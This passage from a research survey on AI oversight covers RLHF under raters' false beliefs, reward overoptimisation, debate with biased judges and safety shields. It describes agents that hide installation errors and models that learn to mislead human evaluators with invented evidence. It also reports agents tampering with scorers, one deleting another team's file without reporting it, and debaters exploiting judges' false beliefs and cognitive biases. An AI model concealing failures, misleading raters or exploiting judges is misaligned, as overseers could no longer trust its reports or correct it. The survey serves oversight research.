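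Comparisons remove much of the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. If raters see everything and choose as the formula describes, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible run of the system, up to an added constant that does not affect which policy is best.

But r_A and r_B are supposed to be the values of what really happened, and a rater can only respond to what they think happened. The unstated assumption is that raters know what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early OpenAI experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so the raters approved.

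Those raters had a wrong world model, and a designer who treats their approval as proof of success has a wrong human model. More ratings would not fix this, since other people watching from the same angle would tend to make the same mistake. Even a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would give a high score to hands that hover in front of balls.

### Training for how good behaviour looks

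Lang and colleagues replace the hidden premise with an explicit model of what raters know. A run of the system is a sequence of states, and its true return G is the total reward over that sequence. The rater sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief from them, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced them. The rater then calculates the average return under that belief. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these average returns in place of the true ones.

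Standard RLHF ignores the difference between the return raters believe a run earned and its true return. If each run always produces the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns the believed return. It therefore favours the policy with the highest average believed return, J_obs, which may not have the highest average true return, J.

The gap between the two has a part that flatters the system and a part that does it an injustice. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's runs, counting zero for runs they don't overestimate, and let E⁻ be the corresponding average for underestimates. Then

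J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less but it is actually worse. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work. The advisor ends up well informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

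The paper's main theorem is that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the equation because the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

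Neither definition requires intention to deceive. The same problem affects *direct preference optimisation*, a popular alternative that trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### A hidden installation error

The paper's running example is an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install a package that needs the driver. In one of the paper's test settings, the attempt succeeds half the time, and success adds 10 while failure subtracts 5. The agent can also turn off error messages during the installation. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because people dislike not being told.

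A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, and the rater considers the two equally likely. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the rater values it at −2, the average of −5 and the value of stopping after the driver, which is 1. An openly logged failure is worth −4, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding a failure therefore lowers its true value by 1 but raises the rater's estimate by 2.

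| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average return | Average return as raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the installation and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the installation and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the second policy. To prevent this, raters would need to be more than 5/6 sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

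The rater's 50% estimate might have been accurate when training began. But the trained agent never stops early, so every silent log now conceals a failure, and the estimate is badly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that a rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly from it would give correct feedback, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

Raters would need less suspicion to prevent concealment if hiding a failure did much more harm. If concealment added a penalty of 100 instead of 1, the threshold would drop from 5/6 to 5/105, or just under 5%. Raters who put the chance of a hidden failure at 6% would then train an agent that logs its errors, while raters who put it at 4% would train one that hides them, at an average loss of 50. The loss could be even larger if raters didn't consider concealment at all.

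Very suspicious raters cause a different problem, called overjustification. In another setting, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But when the log doesn't mention the installation, these raters are 90% sure that a failure was hidden, so they estimate the return from stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation with full logging has a return of −2.5, which they estimate correctly. Training therefore produces an agent that tries the installation with full logging, even though it will probably fail.

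In a second example, the package installs silently when all goes well. If raters trust that silence means success, they train an agent that doesn't install anything, which shows both failures at once. If they distrust silence, the agent learns to fill the log with details they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated ratings for a range of beliefs and penalties. The behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the first example, and did so with only four exceptions in the second.

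### Modelling what the rater believed

A designer who knew what raters believed could build those beliefs into the human model. Approval of the hovering robot hand would then count as evidence that people like grasping. This works in some cases, but in others the feedback still doesn't determine the true return.

Two return functions produce identical feedback if they have the same average under every belief a rater might form. In the first installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were turned off. The true return is 11 in both cases. If the rater considers them equally likely, the feedback determines only that their average is 11. Values of 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with errors turned off would fit just as well. A learner that settled on those values would turn the errors off, even with a correct model of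 the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for what the feedback leaves undetermined, and they give an example in which a return function that fits the feedback leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the rater's beliefs.

The second example has no ambiguity. The rater confuses only two runs, a silent success and stopping early. A false return function would have to raise the return of one and lower the return of the other while leaving all other returns unchanged, and no set of rewards for individual states does that.

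Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the simulated rater's beliefs, in four settings where standard RLHF chose a bad policy. The second version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, tabulated above, its policy still hid errors because of the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

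In practice the designer's account of the raters' beliefs would be slightly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and this error is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to it. This is graceful degradation by this report's definition. But the multiplier depends on how well the rater's beliefs separate different cases, and it grows without limit as two cases become indistinguishable. The curvature constant in reward inference behaves similarly.

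In practice, nobody reviewing a long coding session holds a probability for every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of *features*, high-level properties such as whether a program works. A run's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater cares about it. The rater applies the same weights to the features they believe are present.

Suppose a rater cares about whether a program works and whether it is readable. They give 5 to a program they believe has both properties, and 1 to a program they believe is readable but broken. Working is then worth 4 and readability 1. If the first program was actually broken, a designer who knows what the rater believed can correct its value to 1. The rater doesn't have to judge the real program correctly, so the designer could even ask about invented cases that are easier to understand. But if the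 rater believed every program had either both properties or neither, no amount of feedback would separate the two weights. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the rater's beliefs vary enough to determine the value of every run that can occur.

They require only that the designer's model *cover* the true one, meaning that it can represent every return function and feedback pattern that the true model allows. The designer does not need to know a person's exact list of features. A covering model that is also complete can replace the true model. They suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model, hoping that a simple linear map can translate its internal features into the concepts people use. They present this as a preliminary proposal and leave the experiments to others.

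Coverage is a weaker form of realizability. A longer list of features makes coverage more likely, but it also leaves more to be determined from the feedback.

### What happened with real raters

The raters in these examples were simulated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test with people. They trained two language models with about seven billion parameters each and hired people to judge the output before and after RLHF.

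In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 4,000 words by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, which was programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid evaluators more for getting them right.

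| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

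Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only items that the models got wrong both before and after training, so its figures are not just a result of the models failing different questions.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Nobody had intended these changes. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified deliberately sabotaged programs from another model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance here.

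The people in the experiment were under time pressure, but the training rewards came from other sources. One reward model learned from people who had judged similar answers without a time limit, and the other from users of a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, the researchers designed an automatic reward to imitate evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The study shows that a model trained on an imperfect imitation of human judgement can become better at misleading people who had no part in the training, but it does not isolate the effect of rushed feedback.

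These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages would probably be different today. A stronger model might mislead people less because it is right more often, but its mistakes would also be harder to spot.

Later work has tried to give raters better information. *RLHS* (2025) observes that people normally rate a response before they can see its consequences. It uses a pretrained world model to simulate what a person would probably do after reading the response and what would result, then shows evaluators the simulated outcome before they give feedback. A shopping assistant that falsely told a customer that a product had some feature would lose approval when the simulated customer bought it and was disappointed. This spares real people the consequences, but the safeguard depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulation also included the missing feature, the evaluator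 would see a satisfied customer. Another way to help raters is to have a second AI point out mistakes, as in debate.

### When optimisation outruns the reward model

A reward model can also be wrong because it learned from too few comparisons, even if every rater was right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured what happens when training optimizes hard for such a model's scores. This would have required a huge number of human ratings, so the study used a "gold" reward model instead of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train the other reward models, and its scores served as the true quality of the results.

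True quality first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, even though the learned score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. It happens because, as described at the start of this report, a search for high scores also finds responses that the reward model overrates.

The curve has a simple form. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained system and the original, which measures how far training has moved it. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality is approximately

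R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. If the formula continued to hold, the whole gain would be gone at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who watched only the learned score would see no sign of the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Another curve with a peak fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall in quality than for this exact formula. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not remove the fall.

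More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters. They treat training as choosing among responses whose true qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Moving further from the original system stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, so they advise setting K at about log(pM).

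Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the cap only slightly. If every response were relevant (p = 1), 300,000 comparisons would cap the gain at about 5.2σ, and three million would raise the cap to 5.6σ. Doubling the 5.2σ cap would take more than 10²² comparisons. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

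Aouad and colleagues found that the same law holds when the labels are noisy, but their noise consists of independent mistakes rather than a false belief that raters share. All three studies treat the gold model or GPT-4 as the truth, so their curves show how well a reward model imitates its source but don't show whether the source was mistaken. If the source were the people watching the robot hand, the score based on their judgments could keep rising while the hand never touched the ball. Combining several reward models can reduce overoptimisation, but it gives little protection against this kind of error if they all learned from the same misled raters.

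### How often current agents cheat

Recent tests show that trained behaviour can still depart from what users want. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

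| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The estimates are rough because each variant of a scenario ran only five times. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. That is too wide to rank neighbouring models, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far larger than the uncertainty.

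The figures do not establish that rater error caused the behaviour. An agent that deletes another team's file without reporting it resembles the agent that hides installation errors, but many kinds of training could produce that behaviour. Developers also train agents with automatic scorers, such as software tests, and an agent can learn to exploit a faulty test even if no person misjudged anything. To separate the causes, developers would need to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with raters who see only the final report for one copy and everything the agent did for the other.

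## Debate before a judge with false beliefs

A rater who can't tell that an agent has hidden an installation error might notice the error if a second AI pointed it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on this idea. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. After training, people can use the answers without holding a debate.

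The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point but can assess each one when it comes up.

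### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. On its own, H can settle only fairly easy questions. If one AI can supply evidence for H to check, H can also settle any question whose answer has a short, quickly checkable proof. With two AIs taking turns, Alice can win if

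there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice chooses the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, questions of this form make up the class *PSPACE*, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play gives the right answer.

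The paper illustrates this by counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the disputed range until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes only 100 halvings, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

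The proof depends on the judge's verdict at that last step. It starts from a problem and chooses a judge H for which the formula above gives the correct answer. If a real judge would give a different verdict at the end of some line of argument, that judge is a different H, and optimal play then solves a different problem. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

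### A judge who thinks 91 is prime

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 100. The answer is 25, but Alice answers 26. The judge can test every number correctly except 91, which the judge believes is prime although it equals 7 × 13. At each step, Alice's count is right for one half of the remaining range and wrong for the other, and Bob honestly points to the half where it is wrong.

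| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

The judge looks at 91, decides it is prime and awards Alice the win. Bob had no other false claim to dispute, because everything else Alice said was true. If Alice had answered 25, Bob could have beaten her by disputing whichever half contained 91. Training would therefore reward the answer 26 and punish the correct one.

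This judge is right about 99 numbers out of 100. An examiner who tested the judge on 20 numbers chosen at random would miss the mistake 80% of the time, but skilled debaters would steer the debate to it every time. If the judge instead misjudged each number at random 1% of the time, the honest side would still win 99% of its debates, and its losses would shrink steadily as the error rate fell. A single fixed false belief does much more harm because it is enough to reverse the verdict.

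In an ordinary conversation, Bob could reply that 7 × 13 = 91, and the judge could check the multiplication and drop the false belief. The belief decides the debate only if the debate ends before Bob can reply or the judge rejects the correction.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example of how this could happen. One debater writes a large code change and the other reviews it. Their dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to a call to a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code. But if the judge feels sure that the documentation matches the live version and doesn't check, the judge will side with the first debater and approve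 broken code.

In the first debate experiment, debate removed most of the judge's errors, and most of those left were of a kind the judge had no way to catch. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't prove that a stroke was missing.

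### Premises that both debaters accept

Irving and colleagues raised a related worry themselves. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may use premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A debate follows a single line of argument towards a point the debaters dispute, so it may never reach those premises.

Suppose Alice recommends antibiotics for a cold, and Bob replies that a virus causes colds. Both debaters know that antibiotics don't kill viruses. A judge who thinks antibiotics do kill viruses will accept Bob's point and still side with Alice. Bob can fix this by explaining that they don't, but first he has to realise that the judge doesn't know it.

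*Belief bias* is people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce it, including majority votes, giving better judges more weight, and training. They also say it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge reliably. They think debate works well if judges are above some threshold of ability, but that it is not yet known whether people meet it.

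### A biased starting point and a biased reading of the evidence

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey studied a simple formal model in which the world is a list of features. Two debaters take turns revealing true features, up to N each. The judge starts from a correct prior and updates by Bayes' rule, but ignores that the debaters choose which features to reveal.

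If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all in N turns and force the right verdict. With N + 1 features, even this judge's verdict can be as wrong as possible. For example, suppose the question is whether a bridge has passed all eleven of its safety checks, and each debater has ten turns. If it has, the honest debater can show only ten passes, and the other debater avoids mentioning the eleventh.

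Kovařík and Carey left biased judges to future work. They proposed giving the judge a wrong prior and studying whether debate "fails gracefully", and they suspected that failures they had found only in worst cases might become normal. Their equations already imply that, when the pieces of evidence are independent, the judge's final log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the strength of the evidence on one side, minus the strength of that on the other. A biased prior therefore shifts the result by a fixed amount, which enough evidence can outweigh.

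Suppose the judge should start at even odds but starts at 9 to 1 against the truth, and each exchange of arguments multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 3/2. After five exchanges the judge still favours the false answer. After six, the odds are (3/2)⁶/9, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the truth.

A judge who misreads the evidence has a different problem, which a longer debate makes worse. If the judge starts at even odds but overrates arguments full of jargon, so that each exchange favours the lie by 3 to 2, the judge will be 92% sure of the lie after six exchanges. It therefore matters which of these errors human judges make, and the recent experiments test them separately.

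### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, including the debater. Computers can quickly show that a large number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains no factors. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

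Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which deals with this by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks one whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she has split the possible factors into ten ranges and neither debater knows which range contains the factor, Bob gives each a 10% chance. Alice can't show that any of these numbers is far off, so she gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete with Alice using comparable computing effort, as long as each step involves only a few subclaims.

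An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

The proof treats human judgement as the ground truth. In the last round, if Alice says Bob's probability estimate is too low, her reward is the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) minus that estimate. If the final claim is false and Bob gives it 5%, but the judge believes it, Alice earns 0.95. Bob can prevent this only by predicting the judge's mistake, so training would push his estimates towards what judges believe and away from the facts.

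Stability doesn't solve this, because an argument that rests entirely on one premise is perfectly stable, with ρ = 1. Arguments with many separate supports are safer. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and up to a quarter of those could be flawed before the favorable studies were no longer a majority. The judge could be wrong about one study without harm, but a false belief about how to read such studies could affect all of them.

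### How low systematic error would have to be

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does AI research for its developer. The agent works in an isolated data centre that the developer resets after each run. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results.

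The argument makes four claims: training has taught the agent to debate well, debating well means giving mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low while the agent is in use because debate training continues, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The second part needs good judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they require only a limit on systematic error. Because an AI model would stand in for human judges, they need two such limits, one on how far people's judgments depart from the truth and one on how far the model's judgments depart from people's.

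They suggest measuring the human part with trial debates, including some in fields such as mathematics where the answers are known. They concede that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers, and that people may have undiscovered biases. They also list what level of systematic error is "low enough" as an unsolved problem, and expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

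The answer depends on how the bad actions are spread across runs, as well as on their average rate. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions in one run, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and 1% of all its actions are bad. If the bad actions are spread at random, each run has about 10, and reaching 50 is practically impossible. If they all stem from one false belief that matters in only a tenth of the runs, each of those runs could have 100 bad actions and the others none. The average is still 1%, but sabotage is now possible. Continued training would not help, because it uses the same judges.

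Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims about which people are likely to be systematically wrong. In the counting example, Bob could refuse to let the debate end at 91 and insist on discussing its factors. This works only for errors that somebody knows about. The debate would also need rules for when a block is fair, since a dishonest debater would gain by blocking the true claim that exposes its lie.

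### The first tests with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters and found that human judges outperformed AI judges in every format.

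These studies revealed little about false beliefs, because judges have few opinions about stories they haven't read. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started within five percentage points of 50–50. Even so, in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the dishonest debater had appealed to one of the judge's false intuitions.

### People who start out wrong

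Two papers from October 2026 address the judge's errors directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate corrects beliefs judges already hold, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For example, a person who believes supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false statement about American policy on them in the 1970s.

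Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Each human judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before and 53 after. If debate had no effect, the chance of a change this large would be 2.8%, after correcting for multiple tests. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the final question was about a different statement on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change could easily be due to chance.

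The improvement is encouraging, but with 92 judges, a score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The judges also started below 50%, so some could have improved just by dropping a false belief and then guessing. The final nine-point gap between debate and the single adviser could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues grouped people's separate verdicts and weighted their votes by confidence. Individual judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but this would mean discarding many verdicts.

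### AI judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, in one set of tests without giving them any added beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% before the debate to 90.40% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The rise is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044), but the fall is not (p = 0.068), so it may be due to chance. The clearest evidence that debate can make an AI judge less accurate comes from a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

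These figures provide little evidence about correcting false beliefs, because the models had few to correct. Their accuracy was high from the start, probably because their training data had covered the facts. In a second set of tests, the researchers wrote a general belief into each model's instructions. The belief was true in half the cases and false in the rest.

| AI judge | No added belief, before → after | Added belief, true or false | Added false belief only |
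|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 51.51% → 52.52% | 16.67% → 5.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.27% → 50.75% | 13.13% → 8.08% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 50.25% → 60.10% | 3.54% → 20.20% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 53.79% → 60.86% | rose |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 52.52% → 53.79% | rose |

GPT-5.2 gained most from debate when it had no added belief, but became less accurate after debate when it had a false one. Debate seems to have strengthened whatever view the model started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth, but was still wrong in four out of five cases. The paper's title is too sweeping, because some AI judges corrected themselves, though none did so reliably.

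The added beliefs were also only a rough imitation of real ones. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons to. Some models may have kept their assigned view because of the first instruction, not because the debate failed to persuade them. All of the models are older than today's leading ones.

Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority did (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Expanding the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These results matter because the safety case relies on an AI model to reproduce human verdicts.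 If people change their minds during a debate and the model does not, training will reward different arguments from the ones that would persuade people.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

The second paper, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether style can sway a judge who has no stake in the answer. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same evidence and could not invent facts.

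The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. Some versions repeated an early framing of the case so that it would anchor the judge's view. Others were longer, used logical fallacies, or included specialist jargon that added no information. Including the four unaltered debates, there were 68 in total. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit.

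Compared with a plain debate, the altered arguments shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The honest side's chance of winning is therefore about 17 points lower when the liar uses the techniques than when the honest debater does. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

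The figure may well be different in other settings. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, so they were testing arguments already selected to work. Their analysis also treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although these concern only four stories. Only one side in each debate used the techniques. If both sides learned them, the effects might partly cancel out, but training would then reward rhetoric on both sides.

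Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the liar did. Kovařík and Carey had recommended making this kind of comparison, because a debate whose result depends heavily on speaking order is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. The evidence here is limited because the same side always spoke first on a given story. The two percentages therefore come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

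Only 30% of the judges could identify which side had used a biased style. Of those who could, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. More careful judges may be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to reach the right verdict, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to look at the evidence would help.

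### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies test different errors. Carro and colleagues did not vary how the debaters argued, and measured whether judges moved away from a mistaken initial belief. Liu and colleagues used fictional cases, about which judges had almost no initial beliefs, and measured whether style distorted their reading of the evidence. In the formal model, more evidence can outweigh a mistaken initial belief, but the error from misreading evidence grows with every exchange. People can therefore improve through debate and still be open to manipulation.

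If the two effects could simply be combined, which neither study tested, a liar who used these techniques against a plain-spoken opponent would cut the human judges' accuracy from 57.6% to about 49%. Debate would still improve on the 41.3% they started with, but by only about half as much.

Neither study paired a judge like the one who thinks 91 is prime with debaters trained to find that belief. Carro and colleagues assigned debaters the statements to defend and did not show them what the judges believed. Liu and colleagues chose the rhetorical techniques themselves and did not adapt them to individual judges. A trained debater could look for whichever false answer a judge is most likely to accept.

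Early evidence from training is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters before a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* than standard training on AI ratings. Reward hacking is when a system scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure.

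## Shields that block unsafe actions

A *shield* is a separate component that checks each of an agent's actions against a model of the environment and blocks any that are unsafe according to the model. Unlike debate and reward modelling, which depend on people judging well, a shield needs no human judge while the system runs. The agent can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety argument depends only on the shield, the model and the definition of unsafe.

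### A game solved in advance

Most later work builds on the version that *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents for reinforcement learning. The designer writes a safety specification in a logic that can refer to time, with rules such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified world model that lists what could happen after each action, without probabilities, and leaves out anything irrelevant to safety.

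A program turns the specification and the abstraction into a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks any outcome the abstraction allows. The program marks every state that breaks the specification. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In each unmarked state, the system has at least one action that keeps it safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits only such actions. It can give the agent a list of them to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

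Working backwards makes the shield act early, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. In one of their tests, an agent learning to drive a simulated car around a block never crashed with the shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one.

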